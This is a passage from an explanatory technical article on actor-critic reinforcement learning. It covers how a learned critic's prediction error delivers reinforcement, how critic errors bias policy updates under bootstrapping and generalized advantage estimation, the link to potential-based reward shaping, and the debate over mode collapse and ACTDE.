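# Learned critics as the source of reinforcement in actor-critic learning

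## How reward reaches the policy in an actor-critic learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving numerical scores, called rewards, for what follows. Actor-critic methods split the learner into an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward lies ahead. An action becomes more likely when events turn out better than the critic predicted, and less likely when they turn out worse. The design dates from the early 1980s. Engineers have since used it for game-playing programs and language models, and neuroscientists have found a signal resembling this comparison in the dopamine neurons of mammals.

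A reinforcement learner gets a score for what it did but isn't told what it should have done instead. An image classifier trained on labeled pictures, by contrast, gets the right answer for every example, so its error has a direction as well as a size. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) begins with this difference. The score also often comes late. A player who loses a board game on move forty may have made the fatal mistake on move twelve, and the loss doesn't show which move to blame. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. One way to deal with it is to use a critic, which learns to provide an evaluation at every step, before the final score arrives.

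### The basic quantities

At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Reward is the number that the designer's reward function gives at that step, and in many tasks it is zero almost all the time. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the actor is the component that holds this rule (many writers use the two words interchangeably). The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

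G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later loses a tenth of its weight.

The true value of a state is the expected return from that state if the learner keeps following its current policy. The learner has no direct access to this value, so it uses a learned estimate, the critic, written V. Early in training the estimate may be badly wrong, and even a perfect estimate goes out of date when the policy changes.

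True values satisfy a simple condition, and the whole method rests on it. The return from one step equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step. So if the critic is right about two successive states, V(s) should equal r + γV(s′), at least on average. The amount by which the condition fails on a particular step is the prediction error, also known as the temporal-difference or TD error:

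δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted, either because a reward arrived or because the new state has a higher estimate than the old one implied. A negative δ means it went worse.

The same number then drives two updates. The critic moves its estimate for the state just left by a fraction α of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The actor changes its parameters θ, which in a modern system are the weights of a neural network:

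θ ← θ + βδ ∇ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and β is the actor's own step size. The gradient term is the direction to shift θ to make a more probable in s. The parameters move in that direction if δ is positive and in the opposite direction if δ is negative. Reward enters the actor's update only as one term inside δ. Sutton and Barto (2018) present the actor and critic updates together as the one-step actor–critic algorithm in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic is a parameterized function that moves along its own gradient, and the version above, which stores a separate number for each state, is the simplest case.

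Multiplying the actor's update by δ makes sense because δ estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If the critic is exactly right, r + γV(s′), averaged over everything that might follow action a, is the expected return after taking a, and V(s) is the expected return before choosing. The difference is the advantage, so a single δ is a noisy but unbiased sample of it. If the critic is wrong, the update still happens, but δ is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Other estimates of the advantage rely less on the critic and more on the rewards that actually followed, with a parameter λ controlling the balance.

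### A corridor with one reward

Consider a corridor of three cells, s1, s2 and s3, followed by an exit. The actor can step forward or back. Stepping from s3 through the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns 0. Let γ = 0.9 and the critic's step size α = 0.5, and let all the critic's estimates start at 0. No reward follows the exit, so its value is always 0. Suppose the learner happens to walk straight through in each episode.

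In episode 1, the first two steps have δ = 0 because they bring no reward and the critic predicts a value of 0 for every state. The last step has δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which strengthens "forward" at s3 and raises V(s3) to 0.5.

The critic first affects the actor's update in episode 2. The step from s2 to s3 again earns no reward, but s3 now has an estimated value of 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The actor's update is the same as it would be for a reward of 0.45, so "forward" becomes more likely at s2.

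| Episode | δ, s1 to s2 | δ, s2 to s3 | δ, s3 to exit | V(s1), V(s2), V(s3) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101, 0.45, 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.253, 0.619, 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

By episode 3, the unrewarded step into s3 gets more reinforcement than the rewarded step out of it, and by episode 4 both unrewarded steps do. Over all of training, the errors at each step add up to the final estimate divided by α, which is 2 for the rewarded step and 1.8 and 1.62 for the two steps before it. Nearly two thirds of the reinforcement in this example therefore falls on steps where the reward was zero.

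Once the critic has converged, the learner still collects its reward of 1 at the exit, but the reward doesn't strengthen any action, because δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A mistake still changes the policy. A step back from s3 to s2 gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so the actor becomes less likely to repeat it, even though its reward is 0, the same as for a step forward from s2.

Barto describes the same pattern in an animal that must reach for food, grasp it and bring it to its mouth before tasting it. The errors first occur at the taste, then at progressively earlier movements over repeated trials. He adds that they disappear only if the environment is regular enough, and the critic's inputs informative enough, for correct prediction. If the exit gave a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, δ at the last step would average zero after convergence but would still vary from trial to trial.

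### Primary and effective reinforcement

Barto's chapter distinguishes primary from effective reinforcement, and the corridor shows the difference. Primary reinforcement is the reward itself, which in an animal is an innate, evolved reinforcing effect, such as that of the taste of food. Effective reinforcement is the signal that the actor receives, which in the architectures he describes is identical to δ. He splits it into the primary reinforcement r and a remainder, γV(s′) − V(s), which he identifies with what psychologists call secondary reinforcement, the power to reinforce that a stimulus acquires by predicting something else.

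In episode 2, at the step from s2 to s3, the primary part is 0 and the secondary part is 0.45. At the exit after convergence, the primary part is 1 and the secondary part is −1. The critic's contribution can create reinforcement where there is no reward and can cancel a reward completely.

In this sense, the critic is the proximate source of reinforcement. Reward remains the ultimate source, because in a corridor that never gave any reward, with estimates that started at zero, every δ would stay zero. But reward changes the policy through a learned quantity, which determines the size of the change. Barto presents this as the point of the design. An actor that learned from immediate reward alone would be "tactical", a term Barto takes from the engineer Paul Werbos, meaning that it would ignore every delayed consequence. With a critic, the actor can still learn tactically, one step at a time,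 because the signal it receives includes a forecast of the long run.

Sutton and Barto make much the same distinction between the reward signal, which defines the problem, and the reinforcement signal, which directs the changes that the learning algorithm makes. In a passage on how a brain might implement an actor, they add that δ in effect serves as the reward for the actor's units, because those units adjust to make δ as large as possible.

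They also write that a learner that selects its actions using a value function has a "more proximal motive" than reward, namely to move toward states with higher estimates. This remark concerns learners that look up values when they choose, whereas the actor in the algorithm above computes its action probabilities from θ alone. An engineer could delete the critic after training without changing any of the actor's choices. The critic influences such a policy only through the updates it contributed to during training.

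### The pole-balancing system

The actor-critic arrangement goes back to a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto was a postdoctoral researcher there, assessing the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons work to obtain a local analog of pleasure and avoid a local analog of pain. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an article of recollections that shares its title with the textbook, Barto (2019) recounts how he and his graduate students Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson combined a trial-and-error learner with a learned predictor. The predictor's method of learning turned out to resemble that of Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s.

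Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used an actor and a critic to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They called the actor the "associative search element" and the critic the "adaptive critic element". The critic built an evaluation of states that was more informative than the outside feedback alone. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, describe that feedback as only a failure signal, given when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. In 2020, Barto, Sutton and Anderson reviewed the project, the ideas that influenced it and the research that followed in *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

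Anderson (1987) later extended the system in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, setting the reward to −1 when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart strayed more than 2.4 meters from the center, and to 0 otherwise. The critic's estimates were predictions of discounted failure, and until a failure occurred, the actor's signal came entirely from changes in those predictions. With Anderson's discount factor of 0.9, a push that took the cart from a state with estimate −0.6 to one with estimate −0.3 would produce δ = 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6 = 0.33, and the actor would become more likely to push that way again.

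Anderson ran each learner for 500,000 steps and compared one-layer networks with two-layer networks. Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps per trial, and the one-layer system kept it up for only about 16. The two-layer system averaged 120,000 steps per trial by the end, and failed about 8,000 times over the whole run. The reward was therefore nonzero on roughly 1.6 percent of its steps, and on the rest any reinforcement the actor received came from the critic.

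The one-layer system most likely failed because its critic could not supply the signal its actor needed to learn the task. According to Anderson, a linear function of the cart's and pole's positions and speeds is enough to choose good pushes, so one layer should have sufficed for the actor. But a useful evaluation of states has to be nonlinear, so a one-layer critic cannot represent it. Anderson added the second layer to both networks at once, so the comparison does not isolate the critic. Still, he found that by the end of a run the new feature he examined in the actor's network had no significant effect on its choices, while the one in the critic's network was essential to the shape of its evaluations. He also warned that credit and blame often go to the wrong actions early in training because both networks learn at the same time.

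### Reward function, reward model, critic

The word "critic" has had more than one meaning. In Barto's 1995 chapter, a single box labeled "critic" contains two devices, a "fixed critic" that issues the reward and an "adaptive critic" that makes the predictions. Barto's 2019 article also describes the reward signal as coming from a critic, which it compares to a movie reviewer, and only later introduces the adaptive kind. In actor-critic learning today, the word normally refers only to the predictor.

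The reward function is the designer's rule for scoring each step. It supplies r, and in the corridor it is one line of code. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write this rule by hand, so designers train a reward model to stand in for it, for example by fitting a network to people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. People probably confuse reward models with critics because both are learned and both may be large neural networks. But a reward model supplies r, as the reward function does, while the critic supplies V, a forecast of future r's, whether they come from a handwritten rule or a reward model. Sutton and Barto use "reward model" in an older sense, for the part of a planning system's model of its environment that records what rewards to expect.

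A change of policy can make a critic wrong while leaving a reward model correct. Suppose the actor in the corridor started to step back from s3 half the time, while still going forward everywhere else. The reward at the exit would still be 1, so a correct reward model would stay correct. However, the true value of s3 would drop from 1 to about 0.84, because the exit would be further away on average, and a critic that still estimated 1 would be wrong.

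A reward function may fail to capture what its designer intended, a reward model may incorrectly predict what people prefer, and a critic may mispredict the output of either. Even a perfect critic would not fix a bad reward, because it would only be predicting the wrong quantity correctly.

If the corridor in episode 2 also had an empty, dead-end side room off s2, and the critic had somehow come to assign that room an estimate of 0.5, a step into it would produce δ = 0.45, the same as the step toward the exit, and the actor would strengthen the two equally. With enough visits, the critic should correct its estimate and the actor should unlearn the detour. It is harder to say whether that happens in a large system, on states that the learner seldom or never visits in training. If the critic delivers the reinforcement, does the policy learn the standard in the reward function or the one in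 the critic?

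## How much of the reinforcement comes from the critic

The standard the policy learns depends first on how the algorithm uses the critic's estimates. The error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) contains two of them. Sutton and Barto call the subtracted V(s) a baseline. The other term, γV(s′), stands in for rewards the learner hasn't seen yet, which they call bootstrapping.

Sutton and Barto also use this distinction to decide what counts as an actor-critic method. REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, waits until the episode ends and multiplies the actor's update by the return that actually followed. A designer can subtract a learned value estimate from that return, but they do not call the result an actor-critic method, even if the value network is identical to one that serves as a critic elsewhere. They exclude it because the average update depends on the quality of the estimate only when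 the method bootstraps.

### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update alone

The proof is one line long. Averaged over the policy's own choices, a baseline b(s) contributes this to the update:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ln π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1 for any parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument does not require b(s) to be accurate.

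Suppose a state offers two equally likely actions, A with a return of 1 and B with a return of 0, and a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of A. The gradient term is then +0.5 when the actor picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. With the correct baseline of 0.5, either choice pushes θ up by 0.25 (times the step size). With a badly wrong baseline of 100, picking A pushes θ down by 49.5 and picking B pushes it up by 50. The average is still 0.25, but the learner would have to average about 40,000 samples before the noise shrank to 0.25.

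A baseline affects how fast the policy learns but not the direction of the average update. In one of Sutton and Barto's demonstrations, the learner moves through a short corridor and receives a reward of −1 for each step. It cannot tell the three states apart, although its actions have the reverse effect in the middle one. The baseline was a single learned number for all three states, so it could not be accurate for each of them. REINFORCE still learned much faster with this baseline, using a policy step size sixteen times larger than the one that worked best without it.

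The baseline may use any information that doesn't depend on the action under evaluation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves this for any function of the earlier states and actions. Some designers give the value network information that they hide from the policy, such as the reference solution to a math problem. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), this adds no bias as long as the hidden information is independent of the current action given the state.

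### What an error does once the learner bootstraps

Write the critic's estimate as the true value plus an error, V(s) = v(s) + e(s), and substitute it into δ. Averaged over everything that might follow action a in state s, the result is

E[δ] = A(s,a) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s)

where A(s,a) is the true advantage. The last term depends only on the current state, so it is a baseline and drops out of the average update. The middle term depends on where the action leads, so it stays. The one-step signal therefore has a bias of γ times the expected error in the next state.

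Only differences between actions matter here, so if every available action leads to states that the critic overestimates by the same amount, the extra term is the same for all of them and cancels too. A critic that is too high by a constant everywhere can still do harm where an action can end the episode, because the value after the end is 0 by definition and carries no error. In the corridor from the first section, the critic converges to estimates of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If each is raised by 1, stepping out of the exit gives δ = 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and stepping back from s3 to s2 gives δ = 0.9 × 1.9 − 2 = −0.29. Because δ is less negative for stepping back, the actor would drift away from the only reward in the corridor.

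Most modern systems don't rely on the next estimate alone. They can wait k steps, count the k rewards that really arrive, and only then ask the critic about the rest:

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues analyze, averages these estimates over all k, with the weight on each one shrinking by a factor λ. The average simplifies to a discounted sum of one-step errors:

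Â = (1−λ)(A⁽¹⁾ + λA⁽²⁾ + λ²A⁽³⁾ + …) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The bias follows from the first form. Each A⁽ᵏ⁾ contains one later estimate, whose error enters with weight γᵏ, and the average gives A⁽ᵏ⁾ a weight of (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹. Apart from the harmless −e(sₜ), the total is

bias = γ(1−λ) Σₖ≥₁ (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ E[e(sₜ₊ₖ)]

At λ = 0, only the next state's error remains, as before. At λ = 1, the factor in front is zero, and the signal is the actual return minus a baseline, provided the episode runs to its end. The table shows the formula's results for γ = 0.99 when the critic overvalues some later states by 1.

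| λ | Next state only | Next 20 states | All later states, in an endless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A λ of 0.95 removes 95 percent of the effect of a critic's error at a single state, but much less of the effect of an error that covers many states. If the critic overestimates the value of a whole region of the task, and an action takes the learner into that region for twenty steps, more than half of the error reaches the actor. Critics built from neural networks generalize between similar states, so their errors may well cover whole regions.

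A larger batch reduces the variance of a gradient estimate but not its bias. Wei and colleagues give the mean squared error of an estimate averaged over B episodes as the squared bias plus the variance divided by B. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because a biased method may settle on a policy that isn't even locally the best, however many samples it gets.

They nevertheless accept some bias, because high variance means that learning needs more samples. On the cart and pole, averaged over 21 runs, learning was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. When a fallen biped had to learn to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. They found the bias at λ = 0 "prohibitively large", though they note that other researchers had tuned one-step estimates to work on problems with far fewer dimensions.

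With a fixed λ, the advantage estimate depends more on the critic as episodes get longer. At the first step of a 100-step episode with λ = 0.95, the estimate based on the full return, which uses no later predictions from the critic, gets a weight of 0.95⁹⁹, about 0.6 percent. If the only reward comes at the end, as it often does when a language model gets a single score for a finished answer, the other 99.4 percent of the weight goes to estimates that contain no reward, only differences between the critic's predictions. Wei and colleagues correct for this by increasing λ with the episode length H, using λ = 1 − 1/(cH). The weight on the full return at the first step then stays near e^(−1/c) however long the episode is, or about 14 percent for c = 0.5 and 51 percent for c = 1.5.

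A critic can also interfere by fitting the latest data too closely. Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic, using the critic from the previous round. If they updated the critic first and it fitted the new batch perfectly, every δ would be zero and the actor would learn nothing from that batch.

### The prediction error as a shaping reward

There is a well-known theorem that seems to make all of this less worrying. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. The danger is that the learner may collect the extra rewards and ignore the goal, for example by going round in a circle that pays on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward

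F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, however badly the designer chose Φ. They also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without more knowledge of the task.

Schulman and colleagues point out that if Φ is the critic, then r + F is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is δ. An actor-critic learner in effect gives its actor a shaped reward, with its own critic as the potential. A bad potential can slow learning but can't change which policy is best, though this identity alone doesn't show that the same is true of a bad critic.

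That holds only if the learner adds up the whole sequence, which is the case λ = 1. Over an episode, each state's potential is added when the learner enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. With discounting, the two terms cancel exactly, and the sum of shaped rewards is the ordinary return minus Φ at the starting state. That remaining term doesn't depend on the action, so it is a baseline.

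For smaller λ, the learner discounts the shaped rewards by γλ per step, while the potential was built for a discount of γ. The entries and exits no longer cancel, and what remains besides the baseline is

γ(1−λ) Σₖ≥₁ (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ Φ(sₜ₊ₖ)

This formula is the same as the one for the bias, except that the whole estimate replaces the error. Only the part that comes from true values is useful, because it makes up for the later rewards that the steeper discount cuts off.

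The dead-end side room from the first section shows the difference. If the critic's estimates stay fixed at 0 for s2 and 0.5 for the empty room, going in gives δ = 0.45, as before, and coming back out gives δ = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A learner that adds the two, discounting the second by 0.9, gets 0, so the detour has no value to it. An actor that reinforces each step by its own δ learns to enter the room and then learns not to leave. If it can also stand still inside, doing so gives δ = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, which is better than the −0.5 for leaving.

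A learner that looks only one step ahead still acts optimally if the potential Φ is the exact value function of the best policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the shaped reward is then the advantage under that policy. The largest shaped reward in every state is 0, so no later reward can be higher, and taking the best immediate reward is optimal. They also examined learners that use an imperfect, learned version of this advantage as their reward. The errors can change which policy maximizes the reward, and the consequences depend on how much reward the learner can collect by going round a loop.

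Theorems about shaping usually assume a fixed potential, but a critic changes throughout training. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) credits Devlin and Kudenko with a generalization to potentials that vary with time. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that store a value for every pair of state and action (a Q-value). One receives the shaping reward, while the other receives no shaping but starts with the state's potential, Φ(s), added to each initial Q-value. Wiewiora proved that the two always make identical updates if given the same experience. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, as nearly all such learners do.

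Shaping is therefore equivalent to a head start in the value estimates, which later experience can overwrite. Later experience can also overwrite a critic's initial errors, which is a reason to expect many of those errors to be temporary. But they can last a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task before it first finds the goal.

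His proof also covers only learners that choose actions directly from their current value estimates. In an actor-critic system, the actor stores the effects of past reinforcement in its own parameters, so correcting the critic doesn't by itself undo the changes that the old estimates caused. To undo them, the actor must return to states near the overvalued one and receive a negative δ when it enters that state.

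### From no critic to nothing but the critic

Existing algorithms cover the whole range of reliance on the critic.

| Method | What directs the actor's update | How reward reaches the actor |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a learned baseline | The actual return, minus any baseline | Directly |
| GRPO (group-average method) | An output's score minus the average score of its group | Directly |
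| PPO with λ near 1 | A mix of actual rewards and later estimates | Mostly directly, if episodes are short |
| One-step actor-critic | δ | One reward directly, the rest through the critic |
| DDPG and SAC | The slope of the critic's output with respect to the action | Only through the critic |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now common in training language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs no learned estimate of value. Wei and colleagues note that GRPO therefore has no critic bias, but that it gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether or not the token helped. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy, normally uses generalized advantage estimation, whose parameter λ determines PPO's place in the table.

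Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) are designs for continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints. Their critic takes both a state and an action and outputs an estimate Q(s,a) of the return. In the deterministic version the actor is a function μ(s) that outputs one action for each state. Sharon (2026), in *DPG in Soft RL*, gives the gradient for such an actor as the average over states of

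∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ Q(s,a), evaluated at a = μ(s)

The formula adjusts θ so that the action moves slightly in the direction that increases Q. The reward r does not appear in it, so reward affects the actor only by training the critic. SAC uses a random policy and adds a bonus for keeping it random, but its actor is also updated to increase the critic's output. The theorem assumes the true Q, which in practice is replaced by a learned network.

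An actor that follows the critic's slope can be misled even when the critic's values are nearly right. Suppose the true value of an action a is −(a − 1)², so that at a = 0 the slope is 2 and the actor should increase a. If the critic adds a ripple of −0.1 sin(50a), its estimates are never off by more than 0.1, but its slope at 0 is 2 − 5 = −3, so the actor decreases a instead. Slope errors like this and a tendency to overestimate values are familiar problems with these methods.

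A learned estimate can bias the actor even without bootstrapping. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) train a network to output the advantage itself. The network learns to divide the actual return among the actions that led to it, with the advantages in each state constrained to average zero under the policy. They prove that the best fit is the true advantage, and in their tests on three sets of tasks, the method beat generalized advantage estimation in most environments. The basic form of the method doesn't use predictions as training targets, but if the actor learns from the network's output, any error that varies with the action directly enters the update. Sutton and Barto's rule that bias comes only from bootstrapping applies to critics that estimate state values.

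### When an approximate critic gives the exact gradient

The actor's average update can be right even if a critic that scores actions gets some of the scores wrong. A policy can change only in the directions its parameters allow, so errors that have no effect in those directions don't change the average update. Schulman and colleagues attribute this idea, known as compatible features, to Konda and Tsitsiklis.

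Suppose the critic's estimate of the advantage is a weighted sum of the policy's own gradient terms, f(s,a) = w · ∇θ ln π(a|s), with one weight for each policy parameter. Suppose also that w minimizes the average squared difference between f and the true advantage A, over the states and actions that the current policy produces. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

E[(A − f) ∇θ ln π(a|s)] = 0

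Rearranging this gives E[f ∇θ ln π] = E[A ∇θ ln π]. The left side is the update from the approximate critic, and the right side is the exact policy gradient. The critic may still be far off for particular actions, but its errors are uncorrelated with every direction in which the policy can move.

The condition is hard to meet because the weights have to fit true advantages, or unbiased samples of them, which rules out a critic that learned from its own biased predictions. The weights also have to fit the current policy, which changes with every update. Schulman and colleagues add that the theory doesn't cover how to use the order of events in time to get better advantage estimates, which is the main reason to have a critic. None of the methods in the table imposes the condition. Its value is mostly conceptual, because it shows that the size of a critic's error is a poor guide to how much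 harm the error does.

### Does the advantage formula cause collapse?

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that even with an exact critic, the advantage formula itself pushes policies toward putting all their probability on one action (mode collapse). Their example is a language model that completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The critic's step size is 1, so its estimate always becomes the last reward. The actor adds δ to the logit (score) of the word it chose.

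After "party", the estimate drops to 0.5, and the next "wedding" earns a positive δ again, although nothing about weddings is new. This can repeat forever, so the same kind of event can give unlimited reinforcement. Action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE, is a proposed alternative that subtracts an estimate for the action taken, q(s,a), instead of the estimate for the state.

| Episode | Word chosen | Standard δ | Probability of "wedding" | ACTDE | Probability of "wedding" |
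|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |

ACTDE reinforces each word only until the learner can predict its reward. As in the corridor, the total reinforcement is the final estimate divided by the step size, which comes to 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". These totals are added to the initial logits, and the policy settles at 62 percent "wedding". This does not maximize reward, and Turner and Einhorn don't want it to. They think of reward as shaping the computations inside a network, and would like each kind of event to do a limited amount of shaping.

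The subtracted quantity now depends on the action, so the proof that baselines don't change the average update no longer applies, and the average update changes direction. One commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post noted that an earlier method, Q-Prop, also used an action-dependent baseline but added a term to cancel the bias, since the aim was to reduce noise while keeping the same optimum. The commenter added that a later paper had traced Q-Prop's benefits to a bug in the implementation.

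In replies collected as *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, Oliver Sourbut objected that the estimate oscillates because of the constant step size, not because of how advantage is defined. He blamed the collapse on insufficient exploration. He also thought that a learner confident about which action is best should nearly always take it. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a constant step size, and that he doesn't regard reward as a statement of what is best.

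Sourbut is right that the policy can collapse without the oscillation. If "wedding" has probability p and the critic is exact, the state's value is p + 0.5(1 − p), and the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5(1 − p). That is positive for every p below 1, so the policy approaches certainty even without critic error, though it slows as it gets closer. Turner and Einhorn themselves say that plain policy-gradient methods have the same problem. Maximizing expected reward causes the collapse, and here the critic affects only how the policy gets there.

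Their experiment doesn't settle whether ACTDE would be useful in practice. Einhorn trained a very small transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly settled on alternating between cooperation and defection, which was the best strategy. ACTDE kept a mixture, but the mixture differed between runs and seemed to drift slowly, possibly toward choosing at random. A planned comparison on text adventure games produced no useful results because the models never learned to play. Turner has also said he now thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback contributes less to collapse in language models than he believed when he wrote the argument.

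In the one-step example, ACTDE reaches the same kind of policy as a more common remedy, a penalty on divergence from the starting policy (a KL penalty). Both multiply each action's initial probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescale, and ACTDE's step size plays the role of the penalty's strength. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal policy for such an objective is itself concentrated. ACTDE has the same weakness when rewards are far apart. With rewards of 10 and 100, a step size of 1 and equal starting odds, the lower-scoring action would end up with a probability of about e⁻⁹⁰, so in practice the policy would collapse onto the other action.

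## What a critic learns when its targets are its own predictions

The bias formulas in the previous section take the critic's error e(s) as given. Whether that error shrinks with experience depends on how the critic learns, and above all on the number each update moves its estimate toward.

### Learning from outcomes or from later predictions

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal account of learning from successive predictions and explained the idea with a weather forecast. Each day, a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday, giving 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then moves Monday's forecast toward what happened. A temporal-difference learner updates on Tuesday, raising its forecast for days like Monday because the newer forecast is higher.

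For a critic, the conventional method uses the observed return G as the target. Researchers call this Monte Carlo learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The bootstrapped version is the critic's update from the first section, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. The critic learns "a guess from a guess", as Sutton and Barto put it, because its target, r + γV(s′), combines one real reward with one of the critic's own estimates.

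Bootstrapping from its own predictions often helps a critic learn. Sutton and Barto describe a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. If she moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place, her estimates from the highway onward are already good, and bootstrapping lets her use them at once. With Monte Carlo learning, she would have to average over the random delays of many complete trips. Bootstrapping also works in tasks that never end, where there is no final return to wait for. In a five-state random walk, bootstrapped estimates were consistently closer to the true values than Monte Carlo estimates when averaged over 100 runs. Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that nobody had proved which method learns faster in general.

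### A target that moves

A neural-network critic has no separate entry for each state. All its estimates depend on one set of weights w, and each update changes those weights:

w ← w + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s)

This is the usual rule for fitting a function to data, with r + γV(s′) as the target. But the target also depends on w. An update that corrects V(s) will usually change V(s′) too, so the target will be different the next time the same step occurs. The rule accounts for how w affects the estimate but not how it affects the target. Sutton and Barto call such rules semi-gradient methods because they use only part of the gradient of the squared error.

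Using the whole gradient would make learning stable, but the critic could learn the wrong values. Suppose state A leads half the time to B, which is always followed by a reward of 1, and half the time to C, which is always followed by a reward of 0. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. With these values, the first step always has an error of 0.5 or -0.5, because the critic can't tell from A whether B or C will come next. The second step has no error, so the average squared error is 0.125. Changing B's value to 0.75 and C's to 0.25 makes the size of the error 0.25 at every step, which lowers the average squared error to 0.0625.

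A method that really minimizes the squared prediction error therefore settles on wrong values for B and C, even with a separate table entry for each state. It pulls the later predictions, which were right, toward the earlier one. Treating the target as fixed prevents this, because then only the earlier prediction changes.

### Eight episodes, two answers

The two kinds of target can lead to different estimates even when the critic has a separate entry for each state and goes over the same data until its estimates stop changing. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a learner sees eight episodes. One starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. There is no discounting.

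Both methods give B a value of 0.75, since six of the eight visits to B received a reward of 1. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that passed through A had a return of 0. Bootstrapping gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B without reward and B's value is 0.75.

The Monte Carlo answer fits the data perfectly but is based on only one episode. The bootstrapped answer uses all eight episodes by assuming the Markov property, which here means that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the learner got there. If this holds, Sutton and Barto expect 0.75 to predict future episodes better. In general, bootstrapping on a fixed batch of data converges to the values that would be exactly right if the batch's transition frequencies and average rewards were the true ones.

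If the assumption is false, more data won't correct the critic's estimates. Suppose arriving at B from A always reduces the reward there to 0, and the critic's inputs don't show where the learner came from. The true value of A is then 0. But if one episode in eight still starts in A and the other seven give the same rewards as before, the critic's estimates for both A and B will stay near 0.75. Monte Carlo learning would estimate A correctly. A network critic can make the same mistake even if its inputs include the route, as long as it gives both kinds of visit to B nearly the same estimate, because it then credits A with rewards that followed only the other kind of visit.

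### What the theory guarantees

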